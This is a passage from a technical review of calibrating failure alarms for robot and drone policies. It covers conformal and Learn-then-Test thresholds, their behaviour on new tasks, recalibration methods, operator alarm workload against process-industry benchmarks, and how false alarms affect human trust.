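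In a second simulation, the drone had to fly through a gate using its camera, and one of the researchers stopped 45 of 200 flights because they seemed likely to miss it. The alarm was calibrated on 30 of those flights and again kept its rate of missed failures within the limit. The researcher could stop a flight before it failed, so an alarm counted as a detection only if it came no later than the decision to stop. The guarantee therefore covers whether the alarm comes in time, but it depends on the researcher's judgement.

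Feldman and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mix of failures. The drone could hit obstacles on either side of a room. When the calibration data included crashes from both sides, the miss rate stayed near the 5% limit even when the proportion from each side changed. With crashes from only one side in the data, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes on the other side became more common.

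Some failures need a warning several seconds ahead, for example so that a humanoid can sit down before it falls. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a warning system to an existing policy and let the user choose how early the warning must come. They prove an upper limit on the rate of failures without a timely warning, and test the system in simulations of humanoid walking and of quadcopters avoiding obstacles.

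Under the ranking rule, requiring earlier warnings leads to more false alarms. To require three seconds' notice, a developer could record each failed episode's highest score up to three seconds before the failure. A score that reaches 0.62 at the failure might have reached only 0.35 by then, so the threshold has to be lower and more successful episodes will cross it. Katz and colleagues train their system to limit this increase in false alarms, and in small test problems its false-alarm rate was close to the lowest possible. The lowest possible rate may still be high if there are few signs of failure that early.

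### Testing thresholds against both limits

All these guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets. Luo and colleagues say that an average guarantee may be enough for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because misses can occur together. They report that the miss rate varied little between 100 random splits of one dataset, but the variance they give for a 4% limit, 0.0019, is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the limit. Small test sets probably explain part of this variation.

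A fleet operator may prefer to be 90% confident that the installed threshold meets its limit. Luo and colleagues argue that this takes far more data, and their formula gives 461 failures for a 5% limit on misses. That is more than necessary for an alarm that misses very few failures. For example, 45 failures are enough if a threshold chosen in advance catches them all, because an alarm that missed 5% of failures would catch 45 in a row only about 10% of the time.

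Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends this reasoning to many thresholds and more than one limit. Podolinsky and colleagues used it to limit false alarms and guarantee a minimum early detection rate at the same time, in these steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. Podolinsky and colleagues listed 181.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α, the lowest acceptable early detection rate β, and δ, the acceptable chance that the method accepts a threshold that breaks either limit.
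3. For each candidate, count the successful calibration episodes with an alarm and the failed ones without an alarm by the time the failure began.
4. Calculate how likely such a low count of false alarms would be if the true false-alarm rate were exactly α. Do the same for the misses, with a true rate of 1 − β. The larger of these two probabilities is the candidate's p-value.
5. Accept candidates whose p-values are low enough, allowing for the number of tests.
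6. Use the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate. If the method accepts none, it abstains, which means that it returns no threshold.

Step 5 is necessary because, with 181 candidates, a bad threshold could easily pass by luck. The method therefore tests the candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first that fails. To accept any bad threshold, it would first have to accept the earliest bad one in the sequence, so the chance of an error over the whole sequence is no greater than in a single test. Podolinsky and colleagues started such sequences at 40 different points and split a total δ of 10% equally among them, so each test needed a p-value of at most 10%/40, or 0.25%.

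This standard is demanding. Suppose there are 80 successful calibration episodes and the limit on false alarms is 20%. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly 20% would produce 16 false alarms on average, but a candidate threshold passes only if it produces 6 or fewer. A single threshold chosen beforehand, using other episodes, could produce up to 10 and still pass at the full 10% level.

### VLA-TuG's results

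Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method with their detector, VLA-TuG, in 14 runs on a simulated benchmark. In each run, they held some tasks out of training and calibration to serve as new tasks. In eight runs, the held-out tasks were all the tasks that used one skill, such as pushing or stacking. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each of seven limits on false alarms, from 10% to 50%, they looked for the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs.

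For a 10% limit on false alarms, they report no certified runs, because even a 10% early-detection target passed in fewer than half of them. The calibration sets were small for such a strict limit. One false alarm among 66 successes fails the test, as do two among 90. For a 20% limit, 7 of the 14 runs certified a 35% early-detection rate. For a 50% limit, 10 runs certified a 65% rate.

The table compares Learn-then-Test with the constant conformal threshold and the time-varying conformal band, all applied to the same detector's scores. "Limit met" is the share of runs in which the measured false-alarm rate was within the limit.

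| Method and false-alarm limit | Runs with a threshold | Familiar tasks: limit met | Familiar tasks: false alarms / early detection | New tasks: limit met | New tasks: false alarms / early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 7 of 14 | 100% | 10% / 58% | 71% | 16% / 37% |
| Constant, 20% | 14 of 14 | 57% | 19% / 73% | 21% | 37% / 62% |
| Band, 20% | 14 of 14 | 79% | 18% / 54% | 21% | 31% / 47% |
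| Constant, 10% | 14 of 14 | 57% | 9% / 53% | 50% | 16% / 35% |
| Band, 10% | 14 of 14 | 71% | 10% / 34% | 36% | 15% / 26% |

On familiar tasks, every certified run also met its early-detection target. On new tasks, where no guarantee applies, 4 of the 7 runs certified at the 20% limit met the target. Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that their limits hold far more often than conformal limits, which they say can give a false sense of safety. The results support a weaker conclusion, for several reasons.

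The percentages for Learn-then-Test exclude the runs in which it abstained. On new tasks, its 71% is 5 of 7 runs, while the constant threshold's 21% is 3 of 14. Learn-then-Test produced a threshold that met the 20% limit on new tasks in 5 of all 14 runs, or 36%. The runs that passed certification were probably also easier, and the comparison doesn't show how the other methods did in those runs.

Learn-then-Test also stayed well below its limits. With a limit of 20%, its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was 10%. A constant threshold with a 10% limit had almost the same false-alarm and early detection rates, on both familiar and new tasks, and could be set in every run. A developer could get similar behaviour by giving the simpler method a stricter limit. Learn-then-Test adds evidence about the particular threshold, and gives no threshold when that evidence is too weak.

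The constant threshold's guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate. With an average of 19%, many individual runs will exceed 20%, so its 57% on familiar tasks doesn't mean it malfunctioned.

The summary in the text makes the conformal methods look worse on new tasks than the full results do. According to the summary, they met the false-alarm limit in at most 21% of runs. In the full results, at the 10% limit, where Learn-then-Test had no certified runs to compare, the constant threshold met the limit in 50% of runs and the band in 36%. At the 15% limit, the band met it in 29%. All these shares are rough because six of the 14 runs reused the same two sets of new tasks.

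The method could not work on the real robot arm because the arm's runs had at most 14 successful calibration episodes. Even with no false alarms in those episodes, the lowest false-alarm limit that could pass the test at the 0.25% level is about 35%.

### A lower bound on precision

With limits on both errors, a developer can also calculate the lowest precision to expect. Podolinsky and colleagues put the worst permitted rates into Bayes' rule:

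precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Failures made up about 58% of their episodes. With α = 20% and β = 35%, precision should therefore be at least 70.7%, and on familiar tasks it was higher than that in every certified run. At a service base rate of 2%, the same limits give

0.02 × 0.35 / (0.02 × 0.35 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 3.4%.

The certified lower bound on precision would then be only about 3 true alarms in 100. The rates measured in the certified runs imply a precision of about 10% at this base rate, so the bound is correct but too low to be very useful to the person answering the alarm.

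The bound rises with the base rate π, so an operator who is unsure of π should use the lowest plausible value. One hour of logs at the ten-arm site gave a range of 1.1% to 3.5% for π, and using 1.1% lowers the bound to about 2%. To promise that half of all alarms are true at a 2% base rate and a 35% early detection rate, the developer would have to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Certifying that rate at the 0.25% test level takes about 840 successful episodes with no false alarms.

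### When no threshold meets both limits

The developer should first check whether the calibration set is too small. With 80 successes, a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 10% will usually fail the test for a 20% limit, because it produces about 8 false alarms and the test allows only 6. With 400 successes, the same threshold would almost always pass, because it produces about 40 and the test allows 57. If at least one measured rate exceeds its limit at every threshold, as in the example with nine failures, more episodes won't help.

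In that case the developer needs a detector that separates failures from successes better. Training labels strongly affect early detection. Podolinsky and colleagues label every step of a failed episode up to the failure as failing and leave out the steps after it, so the detector learns what precedes a failure. On the simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling reduced their main measure of early detection by 24 to 50% on average. Requiring two scores to agree, as in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, can also help, but that paper's guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, so the developer would need to test the detection rate separately on failures.

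The operator can also relax one of the two limits, choosing which by comparing how bad a missed failure and a false alarm would be. In the certified runs on familiar tasks, raising the limit on false alarms from 20% to 50% increased the actual false-alarm rate from 10% to 31% and the share of failures detected early from 58% to 85%. If 2% of runs fail, the looser limit is better when a missed failure is more than about 40 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

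A high false-alarm rate is easier to accept when the robot's response to an alarm is milder. Feldman and colleagues had their drone's controller check whether its planned path would set off the alarm and, if so, steer towards the path of an earlier safe flight. This lowered the crash rate from 52% to 14% without ending the flight at each alarm, so a false alarm could lead to a detour instead of a stop.

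If the site can't relax either limit, the robot shouldn't do the task unattended. A person can watch every episode and decide when to intervene, or the site can restrict the robot to tasks where a missed failure does little harm.

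## What happens to a calibrated threshold on new tasks

The limits on false alarms and missed failures assume that later episodes are exchangeable with the calibration set. New tasks usually break this assumption, which is probably why the constant threshold that Podolinsky and colleagues tested raised almost twice as many false alarms on new tasks as on familiar ones.

### How exchangeability fails

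New objects, different lighting or a reworded instruction can change the failure score even when the robot succeeds. Developers therefore restrict their guarantees. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* guarantees a limit on false alarms only for successful episodes from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts its guarantee in the same way and tests performance in other conditions experimentally.

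The robot also changes with use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour as reasons why a guarantee may stop holding after deployment, and recommends adaptive calibration or refitting. It sets its own threshold by averaging 32 thresholds, each computed from a random half of the held-out successful episodes. Averaging makes the threshold depend less on which episodes are chosen, but it can't correct for later wear.

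Retraining the policy can have a larger effect, because many detectors use the policy's internal features. *SAFE* tested two versions of the VLA π0, each trained for a different robot arm. Their internal features differed, so each version needed its own detector. A site that updates its policy should at least recalibrate the threshold, and may have to retrain the detector.

Exchangeability can fail even when the task, robot and policy stay the same, because episodes within a shift resemble each other. One solution is to pick one successful episode at random from each of 19 shifts and use the highest of their scores as the threshold. If the shifts are exchangeable, a random success in a future shift then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This limit is an average over shifts, so the false alarm rate in a particular shift can still be much higher.

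### A small rise in every score

Suppose the highest scores of successful episodes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.464 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a new task, every score rises by 0.08, perhaps because the objects look slightly unfamiliar. The threshold is now 0.84 standard deviations above the new mean, so the false-alarm rate rises to 20%.

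If failed episodes have a mean of 0.50 and the same spread, the rise also increases the detection rate from 64% to 88%. The detector ranks episodes as well as before, so its AUROC is unchanged and does not reveal the problem.

If every score falls by 0.08 instead, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.7%, well within the limit, but the detection rate also drops, to 33%. This may be the more dangerous change, because people rarely investigate an alarm that seldom goes off.

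Unlike the rise in scores, a change in the base rate leaves the detector's two error rates unchanged. At a 2% base rate, the rise in scores lowers precision from 21% to 8%, and a fall in the base rate to 0.7% would do the same. The number of alarms distinguishes the two cases. It rises from 62 to 214 per 1,000 episodes if scores go up, but falls to 54 if failures become rarer. Only the rise in scores calls for a new threshold to keep false alarms within their limit.

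### Calibrating on familiar tasks and testing on new ones

*SAFE* calibrated its time-varying band on successes from familiar tasks and measured its false-alarm rate on new tasks. The rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the comparison detectors kept to the limit consistently either.

Park and colleagues used the same kind of test for their detector, Hide-and-Seek. Its training differs from SAFE's because most of a failed episode may look normal. One part pushes the highest score in each failed episode above the highest score in each successful one. Another part finds the sharpest rise in a failed episode's score and pushes the average score after the rise above the average before it. Neither part needs a label for when the failure began.

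In simulation, the detector was trained on seven tasks and tested on three others, using three random splits. For the new tasks, its band was calibrated on the successes among 105 familiar-task episodes. On a real arm, it was trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, first with cubes and then with kitchen objects. The table gives balanced accuracy on familiar and new tasks, averaged over limits of 15, 20 and 25%. The last column gives results for a simpler detector that uses Mahalanobis distance to compare the policy's features with those of past successes and failures.

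| Test | Hide-and-Seek: familiar / new | SAFE, summed score: familiar / new | Feature distance: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA policy | 85% / 83% | 82% / 78% | 67% / 51% |
| LIBERO-10, π0 policy | 89% / 89% | 87% / 80% | 79% / 63% |
| VLABench (simulated), π0.5 policy | 86% / 71% | 79% / 64% | 64% / 61% |
| Real arm, cubes | 97% / 91% | 99% / 80% | 68% / 68% |
| Real arm, kitchen objects | 97% / 97% | 78% / 88% | 78% / 63% |

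On new tasks, balanced accuracy fell by an average of about 4 points for Hide-and-Seek, 7 for SAFE and 10 for the feature distance. The real-arm results are the least certain, because each new-task figure comes from 40 episodes of a single task. SAFE did 10 points better on the new kitchen task than on the familiar ones, possibly because the new task was easier.

These figures don't show whether the limit on false alarms held. The 71% on VLABench could mean a 20% false-alarm rate with 63% detection, or a 45% false-alarm rate with 88% detection. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only "approximately" on new tasks. In support, they plot the average score over time, which stays low in successful episodes on both familiar and new tasks. But false alarms depend on the highest scores in individual episodes, and the average can stay low even when some of those are high. In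 the bell-curve example, a rise of 0.08 would look small on such a plot, yet it quadrupled the false-alarm rate.

New conditions also affect the choice between a constant threshold and a band. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed, and a band would then no longer match the robot's progress through the task. The results for Hide-and-Seek don't show this disadvantage. On new tasks with the π0 policy, balanced accuracy was 89% with a band and 70% with a constant threshold, and with OpenVLA the two were equal. The gap with π0 was almost as large on familiar tasks, so it probably comes from how Hide-and-Seek's score changes over an episode.

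### Adding altered episodes to the calibration set

A developer can calibrate the threshold on conditions that resemble the expected changes, rather than assume that familiar tasks are similar enough. SAFECAST, a method by Rajaprakash and colleagues, does this with contrast sets. The developer changes the scene or instruction of a familiar task without changing its goal, then runs the policy again. If the task is to put a cube in a bowl, the developer might add a soft toy to the table or reword the instruction as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl".

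Some of the new episodes go into the training data for a SAFE detector, after a filter removes those in which the gripper's path nearly repeats an earlier one. Others go into the calibration set, where the successful ones help set the band. With π0 in simulation, the calibration set grew from 45 successes to 98. On the real arm, it grew from 14 to 23 for π0 and from 19 to 31 for π0-FAST, a related policy.

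The simulated tests used 2,406 episodes per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the original tasks. π0 failed in 36% of its episodes and OpenVLA in 71%. The real-world tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm. The table shows F1 at low, medium and high values of α, the limit on false alarms.

| Test | α = 2%: SAFE / SAFECAST | α = 20%: SAFE / SAFECAST | α = 90%: SAFE / SAFECAST | Alarm in every episode |
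|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated π0 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Simulated OpenVLA | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Real π0 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Real π0-FAST | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST usually improved on SAFE, but not with OpenVLA at α = 2%. A likely reason is that successes in altered scenes have higher scores, which raises the threshold, so more failures go undetected. On the real arm with π0, SAFE had an F1 of 0.15, which means it caught only about one failure in ten. Adding the altered episodes to training alone raised F1 there to 0.39, compared with 0.20 when they were added to both training and calibration. Still, no version at any α did as well as raising an alarm in every episode. The real results at α = 2% also have no conformal guarantee, because the calibration sets were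 too small for a limit that low.

The simulated π0 results allow a closer look at false alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly all versions caught every failure in this test, whatever the α. If the detection rate is 100% and the base rate is π, F1 determines the false-alarm rate:

f = 2π(1/F1 − 1) / (1 − π).

| Limit (α) | SAFE's false-alarm rate | SAFECAST's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
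| 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 40% |

Under these altered conditions, SAFE's 5% limit gave a false-alarm rate of about 20%. SAFECAST halved this to about 10%, still twice the limit. At α = 10%, adding altered episodes to either training or calibration alone gave a false-alarm rate of about 15%, so each step accounts for much of the improvement. The perfect detection rate may not hold at a real site, because failed episodes in LIBERO always run to the time limit.

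Rajaprakash and colleagues' ROC-AUC values need careful interpretation because they cover only the part of the curve between the lowest and highest α tested. When a detector catches every failure, this area equals the difference between its highest and lowest false-alarm rates. In the simulated π0 test, the area was 0.45 for SAFECAST and 0.33 for SAFE. The larger value shows that SAFECAST's thresholds covered a wider range of false-alarm rates, but it does not measure how well SAFECAST's scores separate failures from successes.

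More variety in the altered scenes did not reliably help. Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried dim, bright and tinted lighting, red, blue and marble tabletops, and sentences in the passive voice. A detector that used all of these changes generally had a lower F1 than one that used only added objects and rephrased instructions. The mix matters for calibration because the conformal limit applies to the average over the mix, so it would hold in service only if the site had the same mix of conditions. The researchers say that their method does not restore the guarantee for arbitrary changes.

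### Separate thresholds for tasks

If a site can collect successes on the new task, it can calibrate a threshold for that task alone. The guarantee then holds in full, because the calibration and later episodes come from the same task. Calibrating each task separately also prevents the uneven false-alarm rates that a pooled threshold can allow. For example, two equally common tasks with false-alarm rates of 2% and 18% meet a 10% limit on average, but the people working on the second task get nine times as many false alarms.

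An arm that runs 60 episodes an hour and rarely fails can supply the 19 successes needed for a 5% limit in about 20 minutes, though they will all come from one shift. A robot that receives a different instruction each time may never repeat a task often enough, so the developer can group similar tasks, such as all stacking tasks. The limit then holds on average within each group, as long as the developer chooses the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

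### Weighting the calibration episodes

When the conditions are familiar but their proportions change, weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration episode by the probability of its conditions in the new setting divided by their probability in the old one.

Suppose that a calibration set has 80 successes with small boxes and 20 with large ones, and that a new customer's successes will be split equally. Each small-box episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each large-box episode a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. One small-box episode and three large-box episodes score above a candidate threshold. That is 4% of the original set, but with the weights it becomes

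(1 × 0.625 + 3 × 2.5) / 100 = 8.1%.

The method also counts the new episode's own weight, which has the same role as the "+ 1" in the unweighted formula. For a large box, this raises the figure to (8.125 + 2.5)/102.5, or 10.4%, so a 10% limit requires a slightly higher threshold.

The guarantee still holds if the weights are correct and the scores for each box size have the same distribution as before. The ratio is easy to estimate for box sizes, which can be counted, but much harder for camera images. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell old episodes from new ones and use its odds as the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, here from 100 episodes to about 64. If the new customer sends bags, which never appeared in calibration, the ratio is infinite and no finite threshold has a guarantee.

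### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about how conditions change. It corrects the threshold after each episode, based on whether the last decision was an error. In the form given in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025), the update is

new threshold = old threshold − η(α − E),

where η is the step size. To control false alarms, the site applies the update only after successful episodes, with E = 1 if the alarm sounded and E = 0 if it didn't. With α = 5% and η = 0.02, the threshold falls by 0.001 after each success without an alarm and rises by 0.019 after each false alarm. Starting from 0.464, four successes might change it as follows:

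1. No alarm: 0.463.
2. No alarm: 0.462.
3. False alarm: 0.481.
4. No alarm: 0.480.

The threshold returns to its starting point when there are 19 quiet successes for each false alarm, which is a rate of 5%. Adding up the updates over T successes shows that

average false-alarm rate = α + (final threshold − first threshold) / (ηT).

If the threshold rises by 0.08 over 1,000 successes, the average false alarm rate is 5% + 0.08/20, or 5.4%. When scores have a fixed range, the total change in the threshold is limited, so the second term shrinks towards zero as the number of successes, T, grows.

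The limit now applies to the long-run average rather than to each new episode. A robot with no false alarms for 19 days and a false alarm in every success on the twentieth would also average 5%. In the bell-curve example, the correction would take about 50 successes to close three-quarters of the gap after the scores rise by 0.08. A larger step speeds this up but makes the threshold jump more after each false alarm. Some versions shrink the step in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates, so after 10,000 updates it is a tenth of its size after 100. That suits a site where conditions settle down, but not one where they keep changing, such as when a gripper gradually wears out.

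The method needs to know whether each episode would have succeeded, but the site can't learn this if an alarm stops the robot. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* describes a version that works when outcomes are known only some of the time. It divides each update by the probability of learning the outcome. If the site lets a random fifth of episodes with alarms continue, each false alarm found this way raises the threshold by 0.095 instead of 0.019. The long-run average remains correct in expectation, but the threshold fluctuates more. Letting episodes continue after an alarm is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm.

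An operator could also use the method to limit missed failures by lowering the threshold after each one. Every correction would then require a missed failure, and it would be the same size whether the robot dropped a sponge or a glass jug. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls this second weakness "severity-blindness".

### Testing whether recalibration is due

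A site that prefers a fixed threshold can test whether its false-alarm limit still holds by counting false alarms in 100 successful runs and recalibrating if there are 11 or more. A 5% false-alarm rate produces that many only about 1% of the time, while a 20% rate almost always does. But if the site repeats the test every week and the rate stays at 5%, it has a roughly 44% chance of recalibrating unnecessarily at least once in 50 weeks.

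A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running total that the site can check after every episode. To test a 5% limit on false alarms against a suspected rate of 20%, the site starts the total at 1, then multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each false alarm and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 after each success without an alarm. If each success has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the rate has risen to 20%, the total reaches 100 after about 35 successes on average. Like adaptive conformal inference, this test requires the site to determine which alarms were false.

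If scores fall on a new task, the alarm misses more failures, and counting false alarms can't reveal this. Comparing the scores of new successes with the median calibration score can detect both a rise and a fall. If scores haven't shifted, about half of new successes should score above the median. Among 50 successes, 34 or more would land on the same side by chance less than 2% of the time. In the bell-curve example, a rise or fall of 0.08 would put about 39 of the 50 on one side.

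Both checks should use only successful episodes. If the site tested the scores of all episodes, a higher failure rate would also push scores up, and the site could end up changing the threshold when the robot's policy or gripper needs attention instead. Once a test detects a change, the new calibration set should contain only episodes from after the change, because including older ones would bring back part of the error.

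## How many alarms operators can handle, and what false alarms do to them

A threshold can meet its false-alarm limit and still produce more alarms than a site's operators can answer, because the load also depends on how many robots each operator looks after and how often those robots start a new episode.

### Alarms per operator per hour

Suppose that R robots each run E episodes an hour and that M operators share the alarms equally. With a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, each operator receives

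(R × E / M) × [πd + (1 − π)f]

alarms an hour. For one operator and ten arms that each run 60 episodes an hour, this is 600 × 0.11 = 66 alarms, or one every 55 seconds. About 7 of them are true.

Whether one person can keep up depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports an estimate of about 49 seconds per alarm, based on videos of plant operators handling upsets in a training simulator. At that speed, 66 alarms an hour would take 54 minutes. The paper also cites workload research that advises against keeping people busy more than 80% of the time, which means allowing about a minute per alarm.

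A robot operator who has to walk to the arm, free a box and restart the task will need longer. The table assumes three minutes per alarm, the 80% limit, ten arms and a 2% base rate. It covers the three threshold settings from the cost calculation and a perfect detector.

| Setting | Detection rate / false-alarm rate | Alarms per hour | True alarms per hour | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
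| Loose | 80% / 30% | 186 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Original | 60% / 10% | 66 | 7 | 4.1 |
| Strict | 35% / 2% | 16 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 0% | 12 | 12 | 0.8 |

These figures overstate the load somewhat, because a stopped arm doesn't start new episodes. If someone always came at once and cleared each stop in three minutes, an arm on the original setting would complete about 45 episodes an hour instead of 60. The ten arms would raise about 50 alarms an hour, which is still enough work for three people.

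Alarms also bunch together, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes 49 seconds to handle, a single operator with ten arms is busy 90% of the time, and a new alarm waits 3.6 minutes on average. With five arms, the operator is busy 45% of the time and the average wait is 20 seconds. An episode lasts one minute, so if the robot carries on until a person responds, most episodes with a warning in the ten-arm case would end before the operator got to it.

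### Benchmarks from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their norms come from three documents: EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, its international counterpart. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their figures in one table. The target is about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console. About two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

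The IChemE table draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. IEC (2022) has since issued a second edition of its standard, and EEMUA (2024) a fourth edition of its guide. The new guide adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA has also begun a further revision of ISA-18.2. A site writing the figures into a contract should take them from the current editions.

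The ten arms average 11 alarms per ten minutes, so a single operator would face an almost permanent alarm flood. If alarms arrive at random, only about 1.5% of ten-minute periods would have fewer than five alarms, and a flood would last about 11 hours on average.

No threshold can meet the target at this site without missing at least half of the failures. The target of one alarm per ten minutes allows six alarms an hour, but 2% of the site's 600 episodes an hour fail, so even a perfect detector would raise 12. To meet the target and catch every failure, the site would have to make the robots fail less often, let them recover from some failures on their own, or give each operator no more than five arms.

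Plants also struggle to meet the target. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged between one and two. The mean was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and the companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented in the sample.

It is also unclear how well the target suits robots. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. VanCamp, who sits on the ISA-18.2 committee and works for a company that sells control systems, says such figures rest largely on the practical experience of the companies involved and need more research on operators. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target reflects the ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. An operator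 may need only ten seconds to check on a camera image that the gripper is holding the right box. The Centre says other industries should adjust the figures to their own situation, and for robots the best way to do so is to time operators' responses.

### Robots per operator

Companies seldom publish both the number of robots per operator and the number of calls for help. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, was an exception. In 2023 it told CNBC that one remote worker supported 15 to 20 cars and that a car received help every four to five miles. If the cars averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, each worker handled roughly 30 to 50 requests an hour. A worker could stay under the 80% limit only if requests took no more than about 1 to 1.6 minutes on average.

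The number of robots per operator is a poor measure of workload on its own. An operator with 300 delivery robots that each make two trips an hour covers 600 episodes an hour, the same as an operator with ten arms that each complete 60. A buyer comparing vendors needs to know the number of episodes per hour, the share in which the robot calls a person, and the average time per call.

### How people respond when most alarms are false

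The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* advises plants to consider factors besides the number of alarms. One of the best studied is the share of alarms that are true.

In classic experiments that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

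Probability matching changes which threshold catches the most failures. If operators answer a share of alarms equal to the precision, the number of failures they act on in N episodes is the number of true alarms times the precision:

N × (πd)² / [πd + (1 − π)f].

For the ten arms, the original setting produces 7.2 true alarms an hour, but only 11% of its alarms are true, so operators would act on about 0.8 failures an hour. The strict setting produces fewer true alarms, 4.2 an hour, but 26% of its alarms are true, so operators would act on 1.1 failures an hour. The loose setting would do worst, at 0.5. The cost calculation favoured the original setting over the strict one at a cost ratio of 40, but it assumed that someone acts on every alarm.

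This calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment. At least 25% of the alarms were true in every group, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than employees. At that cost ratio, ignoring alarms is a bad strategy even when only 11% of them are true. But the operator has to go to the arm for each alarm they answer, while someone else bears the consequences of a wrong item in a sealed box.

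An operator can't ignore an alarm that stops the robot, because the arm stays idle until someone restarts it. But they can press restart without looking, which amounts to ignoring the alarm. The site's log would then show a prompt response to every alarm, even though nobody had checked the robot.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they lead operators to doubt the alarm, and misses should reduce reliance because they lead operators to doubt its silence.

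Operators have much more reason to rely on the ten-arm detector's silence than to comply with its alarms, since 99.1% of the episodes without an alarm succeed. An operator might catch some missed failures by checking the other arms between alarms, but 59 false alarms an hour leave little time for that.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested in 2007 whether the two kinds of trust are separate. They had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. The students seem to have concluded from the false alarms that the aid was unreliable even when it was silent.

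### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Several studies besides that of Dixon and colleagues have found false alarms more harmful than misses. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, doubts that this holds everywhere, because most of the studies used tasks in which people had trouble seeing the targets. In such tasks people may not notice a miss, but a false alarm always interrupts them. Müller cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which the errors were easy to see and false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust.

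Müller's own experiments used an easy task. In each of three experiments, 33 participants viewed 48 short image sequences of people near railway tracks and rated an AI's detection performance from 0 to 100. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people the AI had supposedly detected. In the second experiment, the average rating was 95 for flawless detection, 79 for sequences with a false alarm and 65 for sequences with a miss.

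Danger explains much of that gap. When the AI missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, the rating dropped to 38. When the missed person was well clear of the tracks and far from the train, it was 80, about the same as for a false alarm at that distance (82). The false alarms almost never involved an object on the tracks, so the overall averages compare dangerous misses with mostly harmless false alarms. For errors beside the tracks, participants rated misses worse than false alarms only when they were close to the train. Participants judged by danger even though they had been told that the AI could not assess it.

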